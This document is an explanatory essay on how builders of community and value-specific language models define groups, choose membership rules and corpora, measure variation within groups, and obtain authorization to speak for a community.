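# Who Counts as a Community When Training Value-Specific Language Models

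## What a community language model is and where the choice of community enters

A community language model is a language model trained further on the writing or judgements of one group, so that it answers as that group would. The group can be a political party, a church, a people or an online forum. Some builders want a single model, for instance to answer questions from within one faith. Others combine several models so that the system's answers reflect more than one point of view. Either way, somebody has to decide who the group is. That decision is easy to overlook because it often consists of picking a body of text.

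### Base model, corpus and fine-tuning

A language model computes how probable each possible next token is in a given text, where a token may be a word or part of one. Developers train the model on a very large body of text, called a corpus, by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until the tokens that actually come next get high probabilities. The resulting general model can continue almost any kind of text. When someone uses it as the starting point for a more specialised model, it is called a base model.

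Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen corpus. The procedure can stay the same. For a corpus of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the builder adjusts the parameters to make

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

as small as possible, which amounts to making the corpus as unsurprising to the model as possible. Nothing in $L$ refers to a person or a group. A member who posted a thousand times counts for roughly a thousand times as much as a member who posted once, and an outsider who wandered into the forum counts like everybody else. Builders can also fine-tune on judgements, such as survey answers or choices between two replies, and then the model depends in the same way on whoever supplied the judgements.

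### Why researchers turned to groups

Chat assistants go through a further stage of training called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, the developer trains a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, and the assistant learns to produce answers that model rates highly. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, object that RLHF fits the assistant to an average preference and so treats differences between people as noise.

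Suppose that 60 of 100 people prefer answer A to a contested question and 40 prefer answer B. The predicted reward is higher for A, so an assistant that simply maximizes reward gives A every time, even though 40 people prefer B. Sorensen (2025) gives a more everyday example in *Pluralistic Alignment*, a guest lecture at Stanford. When a user asks for a random number, assistants trained this way nearly always pick 7, because 7 looks the most random to raters. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) likewise reports that human preferences vary much more than the responses of many leading models.

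OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said in 2025 that ChatGPT should reflect the "weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view". Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026) presents this remark alongside the complaint of scholars and believers that traditions contradict one another. The complaint seems right, because nobody holds an average of a rule never to do harm and a rule to save as many lives as possible.

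At the other extreme, a separate model for every person is expensive and leaves each model with very little data. Lin and Wei (2026), in *CommunityBench*, therefore propose the group as a "middle ground", on the premise that people within a social cluster mostly share values. Across the 6,919 Reddit communities in their data, the mean entropy of a community's preferences over about four candidate answers is 1.54. If the unit is bits, that is about as much spread as three equally popular answers would show. The figure doesn't directly measure disagreement, because Lin and Wei picked candidate answers that contrast with one another, but it hardly suggests that members of a community think alike.

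### Three things a model can do with disagreement

Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to make models reflect differing human values instead of one set. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three aims within it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, illustrates all three with one question, whether a city should expand car-free streets.

Under Overton pluralism, a model should give all the reasonable answers to a query $x$, a set written $W(x)$. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. For a question about street access, the answers might be to expand the streets broadly, expand them with exemptions, or keep access as it is. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population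 would agree with it. Someone has to decide which answers meet that standard, and deciding carelessly produces false balance.

Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a view that the user names. For example, a user might tell the model to prioritize access for people with limited mobility, and its answer should reflect that priority. When the named view belongs to a whole group, Sorensen and colleagues warn of flattening, where the model gives one typical view and leaves out disagreement within the group.

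Distributional pluralism means matching how often people in a population give each answer. For a question $x$, an answer $y$ and a group $g$, the model's probabilities $P_M$ should come close to the human frequencies $P_H$:

$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g).$$

If 50% of residents want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, the model should give those three answers in those proportions. Such a model will often give a common opinion even when that opinion is harmful. The builder also has to choose the group $g$ before the model can match its answers, and Sorensen and colleagues leave open who $g$ should be for a general product such as ChatGPT.

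An aim alone therefore does not establish whose views count. Wu and Bodhwani treat that as a separate question. Of the 70 works, which include some from neighbouring fields, only 29 specified both an aim and a real population to check it against.

### Modular Pluralism step by step

*Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) uses one pool of community language models to pursue all three aims. Later researchers have treated it as the baseline to outperform.

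The base model is Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model with seven billion parameters. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned six copies of it, three on news and three on social media, with one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning corpus for each medium. All six corpora came from an earlier study of political bias. Feng and colleagues trained each copy for one pass over its corpus with LoRA, a method that needs little compute and trains a small set of added parameters while leaving the original ones unchanged.

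When a query $q$ arrives, each community model generates a comment $m_i$. A larger model, such as ChatGPT, then works with the comments. (The paper calls this larger model the "base LLM", though it is not the base model of the six.) What it does with them depends on the aim:

- To cover the range of views, it receives all six comments with an instruction to comment on the situation with their help, and it writes a summary.
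- To steer to a named view, it picks the comment that best reflects that view and writes an answer conditioned on it.
- To match a population, it reads one comment at a time and produces a probability distribution $d_i$ over the possible answers after each. The system then averages the distributions:

$$d = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i d_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i = 1.$$

The weight $w_i$ is community $i$'s share, for example the proportion of registered Democrats among American voters. Suppose the larger model puts the probability of "yes" at 0.9 after each left-leaning comment, 0.6 after each centrist one and 0.3 after each right-leaning one. With equal weights, the system's probability of "yes" is 0.6. Each distribution $d_i$ is the larger model's output given a paragraph of text, and the community model itself is never used to answer the survey question.

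The larger model needs no retraining, so the method can work with a commercial model whose parameters are secret. But the larger model also filters the comments heavily. Feng and colleagues found that, on average, 51.2% of the comments were reflected in the final summaries, and 33.8% of the summaries' sentences had no source in any comment.

One of the paper's worked examples is about putting an injured animal out of its misery. One of the six comments reserves the decision for animal welfare professionals, another focuses on the written authorization that vets keep on file, and a third calls the act compassionate. The larger model's response adds a point that isn't in the comments, that it may not be up to humans to decide when an animal's life ends. The paper numbers the comments without naming the groups behind them, so a reader would struggle to tell which one came from right-leaning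 news.

The main results come from models of 2023 and 2024. Feng and colleagues tested coverage on 3,132 situations from Value Kaleidoscope, a dataset that lists the values at stake in each (for example, free speech in the case of taking down the anonymous forum 4chan). A separate model checked how many of the listed values appeared in the answer. Coverage rose by a relative 68.5% on average. With LLaMA2-13B, an open model from Meta, it rose from 17% of the listed values to 29%, but with the smaller LLaMA2-7B it fell from 17% to 15%. To measure the match with populations, they compared the system's answers with opinion surveys from many countries. The Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical, fell by 14.9% on average, though unevenly across countries.

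### The corpus defines the community

Feng and colleagues describe a community language model as one that represents a particular community. It does so only because of the corpus it was trained on. If they had put different articles in the folder for right-leaning news, the "community" would have been different, and no later step in the system would have detected the change.

The same raw text can yield several sets of communities. For *RedditPersona*, Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues (2026) collected 16 million comments from 112 Reddit forums on urban well-being and grouped about 300,000 users in five ways: by the forum where each user was most active, by overlap in the forums they used, by similarity of writing, by a blend of the previous two, and by who replied to whom. Grouping by similar writing agreed with the forum boundaries at only 0.319, on a scale where 1 means identical groupings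 and 0 means unrelated ones.

The way communities were defined also affected the models' output. Ghaffari and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the community from the generated text. It scored 0.262 when communities were defined by forum and 0.132 when they were defined by similar writing, while guessing would score about 0.1. Yet the model based on similar writing produced text that looked more like real posts. The choice of grouping therefore depends on whether a builder wants recognisable communities or natural text, and neither result shows how the people concerned would define their communities.

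A builder who adopts the design of *Modular Pluralism* takes seven decisions, whether or not anyone writes them down:

1. Which group is it? Feng and colleagues crossed political leaning with type of medium, so that right-leaning news is one community and right-leaning social media another.
2. Who belongs to it? No person has to meet a membership rule. A document counts because it sits in a corpus with the right label.
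3. Who may permit a model to speak for the group? The design has no step at which a party, a newspaper or a forum agrees to anything.
4. Which text stands for it? Here it was text that other researchers had already gathered.
5. How would anyone find out that the model fits the group? All six of the paper's evaluation tasks score the combined system. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, calls the premise that each community model represents its population well "a strong and difficult-to-test assumption". A good overall score does not establish it. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two equal groups that choose option A with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. A model that swaps the two groups is badly wrong about both, and its average of 0.5 is exactly right.
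6. How much does each model count? Equal weights were the default, one sixth each. No choice of weights can bring back a group that has no model in the pool.
7. Who can change any of this later? The builder can plug in another model when a gap turns up, as Feng and colleagues did with models for Asian and African culture. The paper describes no way for a group to correct or withdraw the model that carries its name.

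### What builders did with the approach in 2025 and 2026

*VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) applied the pool of models from Feng and colleagues to health questions such as vaccine refusal. With all eight chat-tuned larger models, answers covered more of the listed values under a plain instruction to reflect diverse values than with the pool. ChatGPT scored 32% under the instruction and 18% with the pool. Part of that gap comes from the measure, which favours long answers, and ChatGPT wrote about twelve sentences under the instruction but five with the pool.

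*Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) used invented personas instead of community corpora. For each question, a model generated six personas, each with a core value, an ethical framework, an emotion and a role, such as a "Public Health Steward" who reasons as a utilitarian. On test cases from *Modular Pluralism*, the personas raised coverage from 22% to 30% and cut the distance to human answer distributions from 0.56 to 0.38. If personas that represent no real community outscore models trained on what people wrote, then the scores reflect variety and a good fit to the reference answers, and they cannot show that a community's views are represented. *Whispers of Many Shores* (2025), also inspired by *Modular Pluralism*, describes a system of several agents that adapts its responses to the user's culture.

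Jo fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model directly on survey data, using the shares of Americans who gave each answer to questions from the Pew Research Center. For example, 53.8% of respondents said more education spending should be "a top priority". On questions the model had not seen, its average distance from the real shares was 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the untuned model across the whole dataset. This method needs no pool and makes the group explicit, since the group is the population Pew sampled, but it requires an existing survey.

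Outside research, religious developers have made the most progress towards products. ThePrint's *New AI platform for Catholics will answer spiritual questions, offer readings* (2026) reports that Matthew Harvey Sanders, the founder of the Catholic service Magisterium AI, plans to launch a platform named Ephrem in 2027. His company, Longbeard, found fine-tuning inadequate for its purpose and trains models from scratch, according to *What is Catholic AI?*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Sanders. The interview also mentions a search service covering 28,000 church documents. A model trained from scratch doesn't inherit a base model's tendencies, but its developer still has to decide which documents count as the Church's.

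## Deciding what kind of group is meant and who belongs to it

If one developer trains a model on the Catholic Church's documents and another trains one on posts by ordinary Catholics, both could call their models Catholic. The first model would tend to give the Church's positions and the second those of some of its members, so the two might well disagree about contraception or divorce. A developer therefore has to decide what kind of group the name refers to before asking who belongs to it.

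### Five kinds of group

In *Five Faces of Oppression*, the political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2014) distinguishes three things that people call groups. An aggregate is any set of people who share an attribute, such as eye colour, the make of their car or the street they live on. An association is a formally organized institution, such as a club, company, political party, church or union. A social group differs from at least one other group in its culture, practices or way of life, and its members feel an affinity with one another because of similar experience.

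A social group in Young's sense differs from an association, which people usually join and whose rules and offices somebody set up. Nobody founds a social group. People find themselves in one, and it shapes how they reason and express feeling. They can leave, but they experience leaving as a change in who they are. Sharing an attribute isn't enough to make people a social group. Young points out that some people with fairly light skin identify as Black, because a common history and social status define the group more than colour does. Sometimes outsiders impose the identity. Some people in Vichy France were so assimilated that they had no specifically Jewish identity, but they formed one after others marked them as Jews.

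Builders of community language models also work with online forums and with Indigenous peoples, which fit none of the three very well. That gives five kinds:

- A statistical category contains everybody with some attribute, such as adults under 30. They need not know of one another or care about the attribute.
- A social group has a shared identity that its members recognise, whether or not anything organizes them.
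- A voluntary association has members who joined, along with rules and officers.
- A forum or network consists of people who interact in one place or through one set of links.
- A people with its own governing institutions has an inherited identity and also has bodies that can take decisions for it.

The kinds differ in what they can do. The philosopher Christian List (2021), who developed the theory of group agents with Philip Pettit, observes that organized collectives such as corporations, courts and states can pursue goals in their own right. Strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child act together, but they aren't this kind of collective because nothing organizes them to act as a body again. An association or a self-governing people can adopt a position, sign an agreement or object to a model, but adults under 30 can't do these things as a group, however many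 of them a builder surveys.

Forums need a further distinction, which comes from social psychology. Common identity and common bond theory attributes a group's cohesion either to members' identification with the group as a whole or to their ties with one another. Regulars who return to a forum for each other's company could be a very cohesive group without agreeing about anything in particular. Lin and Wei built the community profiles in *CommunityBench* on this theory. For common identity, they had GPT-4o summarise the 50 most upvoted posts of each Reddit forum into statements of shared values and worldview. For common bonds, they had it describe the style, interaction and spread of opinion in the top 20 comments of a discussion. Neither step measures whether anyone identifies with the forum, and the first will produce a "collective worldview" even for a forum that doesn't have one.

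The sociologist Rogers Brubaker, in *Ethnicity without groups*, calls this mistake "groupism", the tendency to treat groups as sharply bounded, internally uniform things with interests of their own. Strictly, a group is people who interact, recognise one another, feel solidarity and can act together. A category is at best a potential basis for such a group. Brubaker proposes treating "groupness" as a variable that rises and falls. In the late 1990s the Kosovo Liberation Army, then small and badly equipped, attacked Serb policemen to provoke reprisals against civilians. Reprisals followed, and groupness rose sharply among both Albanians and Serbs in Kosovo. A corpus from the months after such an episode would probably show a more united people than one from the years before, though the population was nearly the same.

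Young and Brubaker disagree less than their titles suggest. Young, like Brubaker, denies that members of a social group share a common nature, and describes groups as fluid and cross-cutting. In practice, a builder following Young would start by looking for an identity that members already recognise, while one following Brubaker would first have to find out how much groupness the category has, which may be very little.

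### Republicans, Catholics, r/Conservative, an iwi and "Africa"

"Republicans" can refer to three of the five kinds of group. The Republican Party is an association with officers and a platform. Registered Republicans are a category, though an incomplete one because only some American states record a party when people register to vote. People who think of themselves as Republicans are closer to a social group, since many grew up with the identity. Separate models trained on the platform, on survey answers from registered Republicans, and on posts by self-described Republicans would differ.

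The same ambiguity affects Catholics. Young puts churches among the associations, yet describes Roman Catholics in the United States as a social group with distinct practices and affinities. Both descriptions are right, because the first is about an organization and the second is about people. The Church can act as a group agent and has an official position on many questions, but Catholics as a social group do not, so a survey is a better guide to what they think.

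The name of a Reddit forum such as r/Conservative makes it easy to confuse the forum with the much larger set of people who call themselves conservative. The forum has some organization, with moderators and rules, but its members are accounts, and an account doesn't show whether its owner votes, lives in the United States or holds conservative views.

An iwi is a Māori tribe in New Zealand. People belong through whakapapa, or genealogy, and many iwi have organizations that keep registers of members and negotiate with the government. This is the clearest case of a people with its own governing institutions, but even here the organization is distinct from the people. Brubaker notes that organizations often compete for the right to represent the same group, and that some of their claims are much better founded than others.

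"Africa" is the weakest of the five names. Without further evidence, it is just a category containing everyone from one continent. Even a single African country can be too large a unit. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, give the example of Nigeria, which Britain created in 1914 by merging two colonies for administrative convenience. Many people identify as African, and a builder could recruit them on that basis. But a model of "African culture", like the one Feng and colleagues used in *Modular Pluralism*, needs some argument that the continent is the right unit, and the ease of finding text with that label doesn't show that it is.

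### Six membership rules

Once the kind of group is clear, the builder needs a membership rule, a test that decides whose text or judgements count. Builders mostly use one of six rules.

Under self-identification, the members of a group are the people who say they belong. This suits social groups best, because on Young's account identification is much of what makes the group. It also lets in people whom other members would not recognise, and it is easy to lie about belonging on an anonymous website. Less obviously, it leaves out members who don't say they belong. Young observes that a group identity may stay in the background of someone's life and matter only in particular situations, so a search for profiles that contain the word "Catholic" will miss most of the people who go to Mass and never mention it online, and will over-represent those who make a point of saying so.

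A group's members can be identified by enrolment in a register or by descent. The Catholic Church counts people from baptism, so its registers include many who stopped believing decades ago. Registers also leave out anyone who never signed up or lacks the papers. Descent includes people who know nothing of the group and excludes those who joined by marriage, adoption or conviction, unless the group's own law admits them. But descent is an iwi's own rule for membership, which is a strong reason to use it even if another rule would predict opinions better.

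Residence and citizenship are easy to record. According to Taras and colleagues, researchers on culture have used them for decades despite repeated calls from journal editors to stop. One study they quote inferred managers' cultural background from their current passports. Defining a community by residence means treating last year's arrivals and every local minority as typical residents, and excluding emigrants from the day they leave.

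Demographic labels come from a census or survey form, so any rule that uses them depends on the list an office drew up. *What We Now Know about Race and Ethnicity* describes how much these lists differ. In the United States, "ethnic group" became a subdivision of race. Sweden outlawed ethnic discrimination in employment without recognising any racial groups. China's 2010 census put 1.22 billion people in a single group, the Han. Brubaker regards five American labels (African Americans, Asian Americans, Whites, Native Americans and Latinos) as categories, though African Americans are a partial exception. He stresses the cultural variety within each.

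Behavioural rules group people by what they do. Ghaffari and colleagues grouped people by the forum where they were most active, and CommunityLM, a pair of partisan models, sorted Twitter users by the political accounts they followed. Such rules don't depend on self-description, but they include opponents who come to argue, reporters and automated accounts, and they leave out people who only read. Cleaning the data can narrow the membership further. Lin and Wei removed bot posts, which seems plainly right, but they also kept only posts with at least ten comments, which excluded posts that members read and agreed with but didn't comment on.

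In statistical clustering, an algorithm groups people or texts by similarity, and the builder names the clusters afterwards. In *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*, Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2025) clustered comments from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They tried several numbers of clusters and chose ten because the results looked reasonably coherent. Two of the researchers then read samples and chose names such as "financial problems" and "meal-related conflicts". Each cluster contains comments by 6,113 to 10,378 of the roughly 13,000 commenters, so the average commenter appears in about seven of the ten. The clusters group comments by topic, so treating them as communities would be a mistake.

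An algorithm that clusters people by their opinions puts them together because they agree, so high agreement within a cluster is not evidence that a real group agrees. Any membership rule can introduce the same circularity. If a builder counts only people who oppose abortion as Republicans, the finished model will oppose abortion regardless of what Republicans as a whole think. The membership test should not depend on the opinions that the model is supposed to reproduce.

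### Converts, diasporas, dissenters and people in several groups

Four sorts of people show most clearly how the rules differ.

| Rule | People in several groups | Converts | Diaspora | Dissenters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-identification | Can claim every group | In as soon as they say so | In while they claim the identity | In unless they drop the name |
| Enrolment | On each register that allows it | In after admission | In while they stay enrolled | In until they leave |
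| Descent | In through each line of ancestry | Out | In for generations | In |
| Residence | Usually one place only | In, like all other residents | Out | In |
| Demographic label | Often one box only | Depends on whether the label can change | May get a new label abroad | In |
| Behaviour | Often assigned to the busiest forum | In once they are active | In if they use the same sites | In if they speak up, and so are opponents |
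| Clustering | Usually one cluster each | In once they resemble the others | Depends on language and topic | Likely to land in another cluster |

A rule based on enrolment would include a convert to Catholicism, whereas one based on descent would not. A residence rule would exclude an iwi member who lives in Sydney. A builder can often fix such problems by combining rules, for instance by accepting anyone on the register wherever they live, or anyone who identifies as a member and whom another member vouches for. But each added condition excludes someone else, so it helps to test the rule on a few real people before settling on it.

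Overlapping membership is a harder problem, because everyone belongs to several groups. Young stresses that a person's group identities need not fit together. A pool with one model for Catholics, one for Republicans and one for women contains no model for Catholic Republican women, and averaging the three doesn't create one, because belonging to one group can change what it means to belong to another. Lin and Wei take the more hopeful view that an individual can be modelled as a combination of communities. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on their Reddit preference data, and it predicted individuals' survey answers in the SocioBench benchmark better than a method that used prompting alone. This is some evidence that community data helps to model individuals, but weak evidence that a person is just a combination of communities.

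Dissenters are the people a builder is most likely to leave out without noticing. They may post less, leave, or write in ways that look atypical and get filtered out. Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, argue that anyone who claims to describe a group accurately is choosing among rival accounts, some of which come from inside the group. Migration and diasporas make it impossible to say exactly where one group ends and another begins. Engelmann and Susser also warn that a fixed description can push members to conform to a version of the group defined by its more powerful members.

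Brubaker's fieldwork in the Romanian city of Cluj shows that the most prominent text about a community can misrepresent its members. A substantial minority of residents identify as Hungarian, and nationalist politicians on both sides had been in open conflict since the fall of communism. Yet Brubaker found that groupness among residents was generally low. A model builder who collected speeches and party newspapers from Cluj would see two hostile communities, but would be modelling the organizations that claimed to speak for them.

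### How much values vary within countries

Membership rules matter less when the members of a group resemble one another and differ from everyone else. Taras and colleagues tested whether this is true of countries. They state that using country as a stand-in for culture requires values to vary little within countries and a great deal between them.

Taras and colleagues used data from 558 studies based on Geert Hofstede's framework for comparing work values across nations. The framework has four dimensions: acceptance of unequal power, individualism, "masculinity" (valuing competition and success over care and quality of life) and discomfort with uncertainty. After putting the scores on a common scale, they found that only about 16–21% of the variance, depending on the dimension, was between countries, and the rest was within them.

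Each data point in the analysis is the average of a whole sample, such as the students or managers in one study, so the resulting "80%" describes how much samples differ within a country. People often repeat it as a fact about individuals. Averaging removed most of the differences between the people in each sample, so the share of variation within countries should be even larger for individuals. The paper cites two figures that support this. Hofstede reported that country accounted for 4.2% of the variance in survey answers, and a later reanalysis of the same data put it at 1–7% for the questions behind the value scores. Those figures probably understate the share between countries, because a single survey question is a noisy measure and noise lowers the share of variance that any grouping explains. For individuals' values, the true share between countries is probably between 4% and 20%.

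Occupation explained more of the variance than country on some dimensions. With only seven categories, it accounted for about half of the variance in acceptance of unequal power. On masculinity it explained 12.8%, against 18.5% for country, though country had 32 units. Taras and colleagues conclude that a lawyer in Manhattan may have work values closer to those of a lawyer in Shanghai than to those of a construction worker a few blocks away. When they used an algorithm to search for clusters, it selected four for individualism, split mainly by wealth, and seven or eight for the other dimensions. A person can thus fall into different "cultures" depending on which value the builder asks about.

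The study has a limitation that matters for one of the five names above. Because data were scarce, Taras and colleagues treated all African countries except South Africa as one region, and the Arab countries as another. Samples from Kenya and Senegal would count as coming from one "country", so the analysis can't measure how much they differ.

The result also does not carry over to every group. It concerns work values, and Taras and colleagues accept that country may be the best unit for language or customs. Political parties form around disagreements, so Republicans and Democrats could easily differ more on the questions that divide them than two countries differ on individualism. A model builder needs the figure for the particular group and topics involved.

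### What 20% between groups looks like

A share of variance is hard to picture, so it helps to turn it into a comparison of people. Take two groups of equal size, a lower-scoring one and a higher-scoring one. Suppose that scores in each follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the means differ by $\delta$. Each group's mean is then $\delta/2$ away from the overall mean, so the variance between the groups is $\delta^2/4$ and its share of the total is

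$$s = \frac{\delta^2/4}{\delta^2/4 + \sigma^2}.$$

Setting $s = 0.2$ gives $\delta^2/4 = 0.25\,\sigma^2$, and so $\delta = \sigma$. The means differ by one within-group standard deviation.

The two curves cross halfway between the means. The area they share consists of one tail from each curve beyond that point. Writing $\Phi(z)$ for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, the overlap is

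$$2\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\delta}{2\sigma}\right) = 2\,\Phi(-0.5) \approx 0.62.$$

Now draw one person at random from each group. The lower group's score minus the higher group's score has mean $-\delta$ and standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2}$, so the person from the lower group comes out ahead with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi(-0.71) \approx 0.24.$$

The same formulas give the figures for other shares. The last column shows how often an observer who knows only a person's score would guess the right group.

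| Share of variance between groups | Gap between means, in standard deviations | Overlap | Lower group's member scores higher | Correct guesses of group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2% | 0.42 | 83% | 38% | 58% |
| 20% | 1.00 | 62% | 24% | 69% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 32% | 8% | 84% |

Two groups have a single gap between them, but 32 countries do not, so the table illustrates the size of the effect and does not describe any real pair of countries.

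Social scientists usually call a gap of one standard deviation large, and it would show up clearly in a comparison of averages. But it helps little in predicting any one member's score. Using the group's mean instead of the overall mean as the prediction multiplies the typical error by $\sqrt{1 - 0.2} \approx 0.89$, a reduction of about 11%.

A community language model can hide this overlap. If one model always gives the lower group's average answer and another always gives the higher group's, users see two camps that never agree. They would get a badly wrong impression of the people, even though the gap between the averages would be correct. A builder who has only averages to work from can't avoid this numerical form of flattening.

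### Do demographic labels predict a person's judgements?

The ecological fallacy is inferring something about a person from a group average. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from content moderation. White raters may on average be more likely to label African-American English as toxic, but that does not mean every white rater is.

They tested how much the averages help using 111,780 toxicity ratings by 5,002 Americans. Their baseline model had a separate component for each rater. A second version added a component for each demographic group, taking gender, age, education and sexual orientation one at a time. A third had the same added components but shuffled people among the groups at random. If the demographic labels were informative, the second version should have beaten the third, but it didn't do so by a statistically significant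 margin for any group. For women, the macro F1 score (out of 100) was 62.25 with the real groups and 62.41 with the random ones.

That model already had each rater's past ratings, which may have made the labels redundant. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) also covered the case where a builder has only a label and no record of the person. They gathered 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people across five tasks, which were to rate how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text was. They then fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 8B to predict each person's rating. Some versions received only the text. Others also received the rater's race, age, gender and education, or a number that identified the rater, or both.

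When the test used new texts but raters the model had already seen, demographic details improved the predictions a little, and each rater's identifying number improved them much more. When the raters were new, demographic details gave almost no gain over the text alone. The earlier gain from demographic details was concentrated among raters whose combination of race, age, gender and education was unique in the data, with no consistent gain for raters with a common combination. The model had apparently been using rare profiles to identify individual raters.

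Neither experiment rules out differences between demographic groups. All the raters were American, and the tasks tested how they perceived short texts. In the 2023 paper, the researchers expect group membership to matter more when the text is about the group, and cite evidence that LGBTQ raters tend to find homophobic content more toxic. They also accept that a group's average is a reasonable first guess about a stranger. Other researchers have reported the opposite result, that demographic details helped more than identifying numbers, so the outcome seems to depend on the dataset or the design.

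A label that is a poor guide to any one woman's answers could still help a model predict the proportion of women who give each answer, which is the goal of distributional pluralism. Matching proportions was the only goal of Jo's survey-trained model. The experiments are much weaker evidence against claims like "about 40% of this group would answer like this" than against claims like "a member of this group would answer like this".

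Richer personal information improves predictions only modestly. Henderson and colleagues used what commenters had written about themselves elsewhere to predict their individual verdicts in the Reddit forum about bad behaviour. Five earlier comments on similar situations gave 71.4% accuracy, compared with 67.1% for five random ones. But about 70% of all verdicts cleared the person who asked, so always predicting that verdict would have been right about as often. Restricting the comments to certain types, such as demographic statements, did no better than drawing on everything a person had written.

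In the 2025 experiments, models given data on who made each rating were better at predicting how raters would split on contested texts. A builder who wants to preserve disagreement inside a community should therefore keep each text or judgement linked to its author during training, under a code name if necessary, because that information is lost when everything is pooled under the group's name.

### When a weak boundary still matters

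Groups can matter even if most variation lies within them, so that variation alone is not a reason for builders to model individuals instead. Young argues that people's group identifications are often important to them, even when the group suffers oppression, and that others treat them according to those identifications in any case. Neither is true of eye colour. Young is replying to the philosopher George Sher, who holds that there are as many groups as there are combinations of people, so giving special attention to the visible ones is favouritism. Although Brubaker has doubts about groups, he agrees that racial and ethnic categories have real consequences, especially once powerful organizations build them into their routines.

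Drawing on the political theorist Nancy Fraser, Engelmann and Susser argue that the main question about a portrayal of a group is whether it weakens members' ability to take part in society as equals. An accurate portrayal can still do this. They cite a study of image searches from the early 2010s in which "doctor" returned mostly men and "nurse" mostly women. Those results were roughly accurate for the United States at the time, but they arguably helped keep women in the lower-status role.

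This reply is convincing about who has standing to object. Suppose a survey found that members of an iwi answered every political question the same way as other New Zealanders. The iwi would still have the same reason to object if a company released a chatbot under its name, because the objection rests on its history and institutions. A cluster of people identified by an algorithm has no such standing, even if the algorithm separates it perfectly, because nobody in it knows it exists.

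Not every demand for recognition is justified, though. Under Fraser's test, white supremacists who say that equality damages their self-esteem have no claim, because granting their demand would subordinate other people. The test also applies within a group, so a religious minority could not use it to defend practices that make its women unequal.

A group's political importance doesn't show that its members think alike, so it can't justify a model that answers as "the" typical member. It does give a builder a reason to involve the group. But to say that members tend to hold some view, the builder still needs to measure how often members and outsiders hold it. If the evidence covers only a forum, a register or the residents of one country, the model's name should refer to that forum, register or set of residents.

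## Finding out who may authorize a model to speak for the group

A union's negotiator can accept a pay offer for the members even after misjudging how they feel about it, but a pollster who knows exactly how they feel cannot. Similarly, a builder can determine who belongs to a group, measure what they think and train a model to match, without anyone in the group agreeing that the model may use the group's name. Authorization is that permission, given by the group or by a body entitled to act for it, and only some models need it.

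### Speaking about, as and for a group

Suppose a mining company wants to dig beside a river on an iwi's land, and a journalist asks three chatbots about it. The first speaks about the iwi: "Most members who answered last year's survey oppose the mine." The second speaks as a member, although it has no grandparents: "I'm against it, because my grandparents are buried up there." The third speaks for the iwi and makes a concession on its behalf: "We will accept the mine if the company stays out of the river."

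The political theorist Thomas Fossen distinguishes two meanings of representation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains. One is acting for others, as elected politicians do for their voters, and the other is portraying something, as a picture does. A model that speaks about a group portrays it, so it needs good evidence. The builder may also need permission to use the group's data, which is a separate question. A model that speaks for a group acts for others and needs authorization, because it purports to commit the group or settle the group's position.

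A model can also speak as a typical member of the group. Nobody has the authority to decide who is typical, so nobody can authorize the model to speak this way, yet saying "I" gives its answers the credibility of a firsthand account. Engelmann and Susser describe such personas as interactive stand-ins for members of a group. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2025) reports that when four language models answered as a non-binary person and as a person with impaired vision, all four sounded more like outsiders imitating those groups than like members describing themselves.

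They connect this with a long history of outsiders speaking for disabled people. Caretakers and relatives of autistic people often pressed for medical treatment, while autistic people's own preference for accommodations and less stigma went unheard. A model fine-tuned on members' writing might do better than a prompted persona, but its builder would have to test that and tell users that the speaker is invented.

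### Authorization, accountability and likeness

Most discussions of representation start from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), which separates several things people mean when they call someone a representative. Authorization concerns how the person got the position. Accountability concerns whether the people represented can punish or remove the person, or at least get a response. Descriptive representation concerns whether the person resembles the people represented. Pitkin also discusses whether they accept the person as a symbol of themselves, and whether the person's actions serve their interests.

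Research on community language models mostly measures how closely a model resembles the community. Jo's survey-trained model came close to matching the share of Americans who gave each answer, but it could have done so even if every respondent had objected to the model. To meet Pitkin's formal tests, a builder would have to show that a named body had approved a particular model for particular uses and had a way to end the arrangement.

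Whoever authorizes a model must also decide how much freedom it gets. A bishop can read a catechism before approving it, but nobody can read in advance everything a model will produce. Theorists of representation distinguish delegates, who follow the stated wishes of those they represent, from trustees, who use their own judgement. A model that sticks to a group's published positions resembles a delegate. Once it answers a question the group has never discussed, it is acting as a trustee, even if nobody intended that. A cautious body would authorize the model to state only published positions and require it to tell users when the group has none.

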